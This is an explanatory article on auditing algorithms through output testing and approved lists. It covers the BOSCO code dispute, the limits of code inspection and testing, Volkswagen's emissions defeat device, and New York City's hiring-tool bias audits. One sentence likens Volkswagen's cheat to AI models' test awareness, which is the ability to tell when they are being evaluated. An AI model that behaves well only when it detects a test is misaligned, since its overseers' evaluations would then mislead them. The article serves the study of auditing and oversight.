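# Auditing algorithms without their source code: output testing and approved lists

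## Why check an algorithm without reading its code

Auditing an algorithm means examining an automated system to find out how it behaves. The auditor may be a regulator, a court, a customer or a journalist, and the system may screen job applicants, control car engines, encrypt messages, analyze medical scans or hold conversations as a chatbot. The most direct method is source code inspection, which means reading the program's text rather than running it. Auditors often have to use other methods, either because the owner refuses to show the code or because they cannot tell from the code how the system will behave. They can judge the system from its outputs, or rely on a list of systems that an authority has approved or that their makers and users have declared.

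### Why owners keep code secret

A refusal to release source code can last for years, as it did in a Spanish dispute over BOSCO, a program that determines who gets a discount on electricity bills. In 2018 Civio, an organisation that does investigative journalism and goes to court for public records, asked Spain's environment ministry for BOSCO's source code. As Civio (2025) recounts, the ministry did not answer, and in February 2019 the national transparency council granted access to the technical documentation and test results but let the ministry keep the code as intellectual property. A court sided with the ministry in December 2021 and added public safety as a ground. The National High Court upheld that decision in April 2024. Both courts relied on two technical opinions. A ministry IT official warned that someone might mine cryptocurrency at the ministry's headquarters or access applicants'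 personal data, and an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre held that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities.

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court reversed the outcome and ordered the ministry to provide the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). The judges recognised that if the cryptologist's point were enough to refuse access, it would block every request for a program's code. They gave intellectual property less weight because the state owns BOSCO and does not sell it. They also noted that one error in such a program has a "multiplier effect" across thousands of applications. Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests that cite the judgment, including some for algorithms in social security and the public employment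 service.

Without access to the code, Civio reported in 2019 that BOSCO contained significant errors that kept eligible people from getting the discount, as its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* records. Civio still wants the code to find out whether there are other errors, but it had published the ones it knew of six years before any judge ordered disclosure.

BOSCO is an easy case for openness, since its rules are supposed to restate published law and nobody can cheat by learning them. Other refusals to disclose code have better grounds. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, gives the example of software that picks tax returns for audit. If the public knew which entries the tax office treats as signs of fraud, cheats would change those entries and the signs would no longer reveal fraud. A lender's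 formula for scoring borrowers is a legitimate trade secret. Explaining a particular decision may also require an algorithm's owner to disclose someone's financial or medical records, which statutes often forbid.

Some authorities allow only supervised access to source code. Before Bulgaria's early parliamentary election of 2 April 2023, parties and coalitions on the ballot could examine the voting machines' code in a secure environment with members of the election commission present, according to BTA's *April 2 Election Contestants Get Access to Voting Machines Software Source Code*. The European Union's AI Act makes source code a last resort. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, entitles national authorities to a high-risk system's documentation and the data its provider used to train and test it, as far as their task requires. To get the source code, they must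 make a reasoned request and show that they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

### What readers of code miss

Whether the EU has the order right depends on how much an inspector would learn from the code. Kroll and colleagues think an inspector would learn less than most advocates of transparency suppose. They divide the methods computer scientists use into static analysis, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs the program and assesses its output.

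The main example cited against relying on static analysis is Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that a large part of the web depended on. It came from a common programming mistake. Although anyone could read the code, the mistake got through the project's own review and remained there for two years. The best commercial tools for finding this class of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they searched for. Programmers can also hide flaws on purpose. The Underhanded C Contest invited entrants to write programs that pass visual inspection but misbehave, for example by miscounting votes. Unauthorised code also went undetected for years in Juniper's network security devices, although experts had reviewed the products closely.

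The same code can also behave differently from one run to the next. A program may use the time of day to generate its random numbers, so it draws a different sample each time it runs. Most programs use libraries, which are collections of functions that other people maintain, and a new version of a library can change what the program does even when its own code stays the same. An inspector who reads only the program's own code therefore doesn't see everything that determines its behavior.

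Machine learning presents a more basic difficulty. Programmers write a training procedure, which adjusts a set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit a body of examples. Those parameters contain the finished system's decision rule, so the same code run on two firms' past hiring decisions will produce two different screening tools. Reading the code shows which learning method the developer used, but Kroll and colleagues conclude that a reviewer learns very little from this. Full white-box access, which lets a reviewer see a system's internals, including its code, learned parameters and internal activity, solves part of the problem. A scoring formula with five weights is easy to read, but a model with billions of weights is hard to read even for the people who trained it.

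Inspecting the code can still show what data a program takes in and where it branches. It can reveal a line that treats applicants under 25 differently, which a tester might find only by luck. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. The case appears in *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators (for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications).

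### What testers miss

Output testing means judging a system by its outputs, using inputs that the tester chooses or that come from real use. It requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs to a system and see what comes back. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) points out that outsiders rarely have more access than this. The great advantage of output testing is that it tests how the system actually behaves, including the effects of library versions and learned parameters.

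The number of possible inputs limits output testing. A computer can work through the roughly one million ways to fill in a form with 20 yes-or-no questions, but a form with 60 allows more than a billion billion. Testers of any realistic system try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the result for one input doesn't guarantee what the system will do with a slightly different one.

A black-box tester who finds a difference may not be able to explain it. Suppose two similar applicants get opposite answers. The programmer may have written a special case for one of them, the two may fall on either side of a legitimate threshold, or the rule may be unstable, so that any small change can flip the answer. The outputs look the same in all three situations, but each needs a different remedy. The British regulators also observe that an audit of inputs and outputs can show that there is a problem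 but generally not why, so they suggest it as a first step before a deeper audit.

Kroll and colleagues rank black-box evaluation as the least powerful method. A tester with white-box access, who can read the code, can run every test an outsider can and also choose better ones. If the tester sees from the code that the program treats all inputs of some class identically, one test covers the whole class. People disagree about how much of this extra access auditors need in practice.

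### Why no general procedure exists

Mathematicians showed long ago, with a short argument, that no combination of reading and running code can determine for every program whether it has a given fault.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

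The extension applies, for example, to the question of whether a benefits program ever refuses an eligible applicant. For any program M, someone could write a benefits program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, refuses everybody. The new program would wrongly refuse applicants only if M finishes. A program that could detect wrongful refusals in every benefits program could therefore also determine whether M finishes, whatever M is, which Turing had shown no program can do.

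The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but people can still prove facts about a particular program, especially one written with proof in mind. Researchers have verified entire operating systems this way. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but far too many to check one by one. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise builders to decide in advance which facts about the system must hold for every input, and to design the software so that those facts can be proved. They add that a proof shows only that software matches its specification, which may still be unlawful or foolish.

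This is good advice for a government commissioning a new system. It is much less useful to a regulator examining a finished product from a company that didn't follow it, which is the more common situation. That regulator has to rely on testing, and needs to know what conclusions tests can support.

### Designs of output testing

Most output tests follow one of four designs:

- Paired inputs: the tester submits two cases that are alike except for one attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and compares the results.
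- Simulated users: the tester opens accounts with chosen characteristics on a live service, as Britain's advertising regulator did with digital avatars to find out whether children were getting gambling advertisements.
- Data from real users: volunteers pass on what a service shows them, for example through a browser add-on that records advertisements.
- Cases with known answers: the tester runs the system where the correct output is already known and counts the errors. When the aim is to show that a system is accurate enough for its stated use, this is called validation.

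The choice of test depends largely on whether a right answer exists. A laboratory that prepares a blood sample knows whose blood it contains and can check an algorithm's answer against that. Tests of hiring tools tend to compare groups or pairs of applicants instead, because nobody knows in the same sense who deserved an interview. Sometimes the right answer is known only later. The news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, by comparing its predictions with what happened over the following two years.

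Testers also have to trade control against realism. With paired inputs, they can trace a difference in output to the attribute that changed, but invented cases may not resemble the ones the system handles in use. Data from real users come from actual use, but the tester cannot hold anything constant.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 cases and the system gets every one right. Let p be the true failure rate, the share of cases in ordinary use that the system gets wrong. If the tester picks the cases at random from ordinary use, the chance that n of them in a row come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention, 95% confidence, is to rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest rate left standing solves

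(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%. A system that fails three times in a thousand would still pass the whole test about one time in twenty, and if it goes on to make a million decisions it will get some 3,000 of them wrong. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the tester needs about three million clean cases.

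The same arithmetic applies to each group of people separately, and the uncertainty is greater because each group has fewer cases. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases concern wheelchair users, a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of about 14% among them.

All of this assumes that the test cases resemble ordinary use, that the tester can recognise a failure, and that failures occur at random. The last assumption fails if someone has planted a fault. For example, a program might misbehave only when one input field holds a particular 64-bit value, which is a sequence of 64 ones and zeros. There are 2⁶⁴ such values, about 18 billion billion. A billion random tests would have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of including the right one. Even a machine that tried a billion new values every second would need 292 years to get through half of them.

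The 3/n rule is still correct here. The fault would almost never occur in random use. But whoever planted it knows the value and can send it at will, so a failure rate calculated from random inputs does not measure the danger. An inspector who reads the code has at least some chance of noticing a comparison with one unusual number. The trigger can also be the test itself, as when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly under laboratory conditions.

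### Approved lists and disclosure registers

Few people who depend on an algorithm can run thousands of tests on it. A list lets them rely on someone else's work, but two kinds of list are easy to confuse. An approved list names the algorithms or products that an authority has checked and permits for a stated use. A disclosure register records algorithms that their users or makers declare, and nobody approves them.

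The British regulators make much the same distinction when they discuss how to close the gap between what companies know about their systems and what everyone else knows. One option they mention is to review systems against highly specified standards before they go on sale, so that only those with certain characteristics enter the market. Another is a duty of transparency. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Standard falls under transparency, since it helps public bodies explain which algorithmic tools they use and why.

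An approved list is only as reliable as the check behind it. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation therapy machine that was approved for use on patients based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it give unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths. Listing an algorithm in a register involves a smaller claim than approval and is easier to keep accurate, though readers can mistake an entry for an endorsement. Civio has campaigned for a mandatory national register of algorithms in Spain. Such a register would have shown the public that BOSCO existed and what it was for, but not that the program was turning away people who qualified.

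### Three questions for any check

A clean result covers only the inputs the tester tried, the kinds of failure they looked for and the use they had in mind. The British regulators caution that a certificate for one use of an algorithm does not carry over to others, because a new setting brings different risks.

Kroll and colleagues observe that however much an owner discloses, people can doubt that the version the tester examined is the one in use. Logs do not settle the question, because an operator can rewrite them. Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The owner computes a short value from the program file and publishes it. Nobody can work back from the value to the code, and in practice nobody can produce a different file that matches it. If a court later obtains the code, it can confirm that the file is the one the owner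 committed to. This does not prove that the owner ran that file, so their proposal also includes zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about a secret without revealing it.

A check can go out of date when the algorithm changes. Some models learn from each new case, so any disclosure about them is out of date as soon as the owner makes it. Others change on a schedule. The British regulators report that some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, and that earlier performance figures may not hold afterwards. They also report that some models now retrain on each user's own device and come to differ from one another. They suggest an expiry date for audit certificates, and Stanford HAI recommends auditing continuously. Authorities that keep approved lists can demand re-approval, a new check before a changed version may be used under the old permission, but repairs then have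 to wait for approval like any other change.

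## Volkswagen's diesel cars: software that passed the laboratory test

For about seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test and weakened them in ordinary driving. Official tests of new and used cars did not detect the excess pollution. University researchers found it by driving two of the cars around California with measuring equipment on board, without reading any of the engine software.

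### How a diesel car got its certificate

In the United States a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. The main test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a rig that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. A driver follows a second-by-second speed schedule, called a cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main cycle, the FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km. Shorter cycles test fast driving and driving with the air conditioning on.

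Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* (2017) that because the test cycle is public, any independent party can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. But a manufacturer that knows the exact conditions can make a car behave differently under them. From 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. Official tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

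American law calls such a mechanism a defeat device and forbids it, with exceptions for starting the engine, for emergency vehicles and for protecting the car from damage. Manufacturers applying for a certificate must also list every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any feature that senses driving conditions and adjusts the emission controls in response. According to ICCT (2016), the research group that had commissioned the Californian road tests, the list must justify each device and state which parameters it senses. But a company that intends to cheat can leave a defeat device off the list, and the EPA did not routinely read the software to check.

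Testing continued after the cars were sold. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes how manufacturers test cars already in use and how the EPA retests a few dozen a year at its own laboratory. Neither programme showed a problem with Volkswagen's diesels, because these tests also took place on dynamometers, using the same standard cycles. If a car behaves well whenever a particular test is running, repeating that test reveals almost nothing new.

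Nor was the trick new. Yacobucci lists cases going back to 1973, when the EPA accused both Chrysler and Volkswagen of using defeat devices.

### The road tests in California

The investigation began after researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The same models had passed in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to know how diesels built for the stricter American limit would perform, and hired a team at West Virginia University to find out. The award was small, about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

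Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars without naming the makes. West Virginia University later confirmed that two were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015), and Yacobucci identifies the car that did well as a BMW. The Volkswagens had the same 2.0-litre engine but cleaned their exhaust differently. One trapped nitrogen oxides and periodically burned them off with extra fuel, and the other injected a urea solution into the exhaust, as the BMW did.

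The team drove five fixed routes, most of them at least twice. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions in grams per kilometre. The limit was 0.043.

| Test | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | BMW with urea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, Los Angeles area (70 km) | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Downtown Los Angeles (26 km) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mountain road to Mt. Baldy and back (59 km) | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
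| Downtown San Diego (21 km) | 1.48 | 0.68 | not driven |
| Downtown San Francisco (27 km) | not driven | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| FTP-75 cycle in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |

Thompson and colleagues summarise the emissions as 15 to 35 times the limit for the Volkswagen with the trap and 5 to 20 times for the one with urea. They also drove the urea-equipped Volkswagen almost 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches with cruise control set to 120 km/h, its emissions stayed below the limit.

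The most important results are in the last row of the table. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board (CARB), ran both Volkswagens through the official cycle at its own laboratory, and both emitted around half the limit or less. So the cars were not broken, and a scan had found no fault codes. Errors in the portable equipment did not explain the road results either, since its total nitrogen oxide readings were within about 10% of the laboratory's when both measured the same car. The road tests even had easier starting conditions, because they began with a warm engine, whereas the official cycle includes a cold start, when emission controls work badly.

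The results from the downtown Los Angeles route make it much less likely that the Volkswagens exceeded the limit only because real streets are harder on an engine than the official cycle. The route follows, with small changes, the streets that regulators originally used to develop the cycle, yet the cars emitted about 23 and 19 times the limit there. Traffic was slower than in the official version, but that alone probably does not explain so large a gap.

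Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They took the clean laboratory results as confirmation that the cars were "operating as intended", though Volkswagen had in fact programmed its cars to pass the test. They suggested that the urea-equipped car might have had too small a catalyst, or a setting that saved urea to reduce refills. They also confined their conclusions to the three vehicles. This caution was reasonable, because the BMW also emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road, and a bad result on one hard route does not prove that a car detects tests.

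### From the road results to Volkswagen's admission

Another sixteen months passed before these figures led to a formal accusation. According to Yacobucci's account of the EPA's notice, Volkswagen first told the regulators that a software problem had caused the emissions and that a voluntary recall would fix it. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted to EPA and CARB staff that it had used a defeat device in its 2.0-litre diesels. The date comes from a letter CARB (2015) sent the company two months later.

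The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. It covered nearly half a million cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had reportedly installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

A week later the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices, and began testing every 2015 and 2016 light diesel model on the American market. CARB also added a new screening approach to the standard cycles. On 2 November the EPA issued a second notice, covering 3.0-litre Volkswagens, Audis and a Porsche that emitted up to nine times the limit. According to the agency's announcement, reprinted by ScienceBlog, laboratories of the EPA, CARB and Environment Canada had found the violations with tests designed to detect defeat devices. Volkswagen then disclosed that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had the device.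 The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 American vehicles.

Laboratory tests, and not only road tests, can expose such software. Government laboratories caught the larger engines, the subject of the second notice, within weeks once they stopped relying on the standard cycles alone. The weakness was that the manufacturer could predict the standard test in every detail. Researchers who test AI models face a similar problem with test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

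In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, on top of civil settlements worth billions. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud.

The cars also needed repairs, and American regulators required separate approval for each repair. Between January 2017 and July 2018, the EPA and CARB approved modifications for one group of vehicles at a time. They rejected Volkswagen's proposal for Passats with manual gearboxes.

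### What the engine software revealed

Road tests had shown that the cars polluted far more in use than in the laboratory, but not why. Finding the cause required examining the software itself, which Contag and colleagues did without the original source code. They worked from firmware, the compiled program that runs on a car's engine computer, which they obtained from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. Technical documents that circulate among the same enthusiasts helped them interpret it.

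Researchers found a block of logic that compared the course of each drive with the profiles of known emissions tests. When the drive no longer fitted any of them, the software could switch the engine to different settings. Some of the stored profiles closely followed official test cycles. An undersized catalyst, which might explain high emissions on a hill, would not explain why an engine computer held a description of the government's test. The documents call the whole block an "acoustic condition", a label unlikely to draw much attention from an inspector looking for emission controls.

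The researchers then wrote a program that used static analysis to search for this kind of logic, so no engine had to run. Of the 924 firmware files it analysed successfully, 406 contained a potential defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one active test profile. The typical file took under two minutes, far less than a session on a dynamometer.

Because the files spanned eight years, they also showed how the device had changed. Versions from 2007 checked for five profiles and later ones for as many as ten. In December 2014, when CARB was already looking into Volkswagen's emissions, some Passat firmware gained another check that made the detection more selective. That change is hard to explain as an old mistake that nobody had cleaned up. Contag and colleagues also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled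 it through its own settings, a division of responsibility that exhaust measurements could not have revealed.

Cleaning diesel exhaust uses fuel and wears out parts, which helps explain Volkswagen's motive. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that the company's soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when Volkswagen had to guarantee it for 120,000.

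Software analysis still cannot replace the road tests. Contag and colleagues knew what to look for because others had already exposed it. A premium car can contain 100 million lines of code, and their program recognises only devices built around test profiles. They had to identify a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X by hand, and they say that their automated method has limited coverage of such designs. The road tests required no theory of how the cheating worked, which is an advantage when a manufacturer can choose how to cheat.

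### Europe's on-road test and its limits

The European Union was already working on a less predictable test when the scandal broke. Thompson and colleagues report that a European working group had considered two promising options, generating random driving cycles in the laboratory or measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. ICCT (2014) combined measurements from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars, and members of the working group supplied most of the European data. European rules were also weaker than American ones in other respects, since emissions standards applied only to newly produced cars and the rules included no surveillance testing afterwards.

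After the American revelations, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Unlike Volkswagen, most of these manufacturers did not conceal what their software did. They argued that the law allowed them to reduce emission controls to protect the engine. Road tests could not settle this dispute because it was about what a legal exemption meant.

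The EU chose to test cars on the road. New car models have had to pass its Real Driving Emissions test since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. A trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and combines city streets, country roads and motorway. Traffic and weather vary, so software has no fixed speed profile to match. The test still has published boundaries, including ranges of temperature and altitude, and a manufacturer could in principle weaken the emissions controls outside them. The first version also allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, though the EU later tightened this.

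Two other changes addressed what a road test misses. Rules from 2016 require manufacturers to describe their emission-control strategies to the approval authority, including any that reduce the controls under particular conditions. An examiner can compare this declaration with the car's behaviour, but if nobody does, it has the same weakness as the American list. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market, while the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

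In *Catching Defeat Devices*, Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) propose a seven-step method that outsiders can use to find suspicious strategies by testing vehicles systematically, without access to the code. ICCT says they demonstrated it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

European judges have narrowed the exemption that many manufacturers relied on. In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which systematically improves a car's emissions during approval tests is an illegal defeat device, and that preventing engine wear does not justify it. In July 2022 the court considered Volkswagen's software update to fix its European cars, which kept one of the main emission controls fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C. The court held that such a device is illegal if it would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions, even when its purpose is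 to protect the engine.

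## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires regular tests of hiring software for sex and race bias. It sets no level of bias at which a tool fails, whereas a car model that emits too much nitrogen oxide in the official test cannot legally go on sale. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Auditors test a tool's outputs by comparing how often it favours applicants from different groups. The law gives them no right to see the code.

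### What employers must do

The law covers automated employment decision tools. New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill that became Local Law 144, defines them as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening job candidates or employees up for promotion.

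The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight in its decisions therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same tool's score 40% and an interview 60% doesn't. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

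A covered employer must commission an independent audit no more than a year before it uses the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

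The employer must then publish a summary on its website, with the results for each group, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications the tool will assess, at least ten business days beforehand. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues note that employers need to grant this only where another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

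Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Employers are fined only for a missing audit or notice. The department's guidance confirms that under this law they may keep using a tool whatever its audit finds. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* contrasts the city's rule with amended state law, under which an employer may have to justify a practice by business necessity.

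Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose audit results but doesn't require the city to approve the tools. It doesn't create a register of disclosures, because each employer posts its summary on its own website and nobody has to send the city a copy.

### How the impact ratio works

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

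That is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American federal agencies use in discrimination cases. They generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls it a rule of thumb. A ratio just above or below 0.8 is not enough to establish whether illegal discrimination occurred.

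Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. With so many groups, some are tiny. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, includes an example in which a tool screens the CVs of 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. The women's ratio is 0.979. The lowest ratio for any combined group is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom 7 of 17 advanced. If one more had advanced, the group's ratio would have been 0.90.

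An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This keeps unstable numbers out of the summary but also removes the smallest groups from the comparison. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

Some tools score applicants instead of deciding who advances. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. Employers rarely interview half of their applicants, so comparing groups at the median can be misleading. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the official ratio for women is 50%/50%, or 1. But if men have nine of the ten highest scores and the employer interviews only the top ten, the women's ratio is 1%/9%, or 0.11.

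In the city's example for scoring tools, an employer rates applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women (25%) scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men (75%), which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, that employer could publish these results and keep using the tool.

An impact ratio also doesn't show why two groups fared differently. The tool may have responded to applicants' sex or race, or the groups may have differed in experience and qualifications. Paired inputs, where only the name on an application changes, come closer to showing the cause. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on invented profiles of this kind, treats paired inputs and impact ratios as complements. It also identifies that an agent may demand extra evidence from candidates of some groups before it decides, a form of unequal treatment that current hiring audits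 do not examine.

### When applicants do not state their sex or race

Applicants often leave the questions about sex and race blank. The auditor must report how many did so, but excludes them from the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

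s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x).

Both bounds are calculated as if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower bound is the rate if the tool rejected all of them, and the upper bound is the rate if they all advanced.

Suppose the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 (about 27%), if none of the 50 were selected, to 90/150 (60%), if all of them were. With the men's rate still at 50%, the women's impact ratio would be between 0.53 and 1.2. The tool looks badly skewed against women at the low end, while at the high end women are the most selected group and men have a ratio of 0.83. The published summary would show a ratio of 0.8 and a note that the auditor had excluded 50 people.

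Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are extreme, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. An auditor could narrow the bounds without learning anyone's sex, because the employer's records show which of the 50 advanced. Suppose 20 did, and hold the men's rate at 50%. In the worst case for women, all 30 rejected applicants were women and the other 20 were not, which gives women a rate of 40/130 and a ratio of 0.62. In the best case, only the 20 who advanced were women, which gives 60/120 and a ratio of 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing selection rates for applicants of unknown sex or race, which the law does not require. Employers cannot estimate the missing data, because the department forbids audits based on inferred demographic data.

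Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. The researchers calculated bounds on the impact ratios where an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data. The lower bound fell below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share below 0.8 dropped to 28%. That assumption is more plausible than the worst case, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

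### What the published audits contained

Six researchers spent hundreds of hours assembling those 116 audits, which employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The audits came in 44 reports, each covering one or more tools or positions. The team searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, copied the results into a common format and checked each entry against the original. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

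In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. An audit with a dozen or more small groups will often contain a low ratio by chance, so this figure doesn't show that half of the tools broke the law. But it does show that a news headline Gerchick and colleagues quote, about companies proving their software "isn't sexist or racist", was wrong about what the audits would deliver.

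Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of the tool's decisions about real applicants. This is the best feature of the law's design, because the data come from ordinary use rather than a staged test like the one Volkswagen's cars recognised. The larger weakness is that an auditor may pool these records across employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed data, however little, or if it is using the tool for the first time. Employers set their own cut-off scores, so one could be rejecting far more women than the others while the pooled ratio looks acceptable.

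Readers often could not tell whose applicants an audit described. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports from different companies. They think the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. Pooling data from several employers could be an innocent explanation, but JetBlue applicants still can't learn from the company's report how the tool treats people who apply there.

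Auditors may use test data if there is too little historical data, and the department has set no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are roughly equal for every group whatever the tool would have done, so such an audit contains no information about the tool. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

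Readers also have trouble tracking a tool from one year to the next. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, replacing the earlier one. The reports often gave no version number, so if a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, readers could not tell whether the vendor had improved the model or different people had applied. The law requires a yearly audit but not a new one when the vendor updates the tool in between, although some companies retrain their models every week.

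### Employers that published nothing

Most employers have posted no audit. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. With some help from the employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

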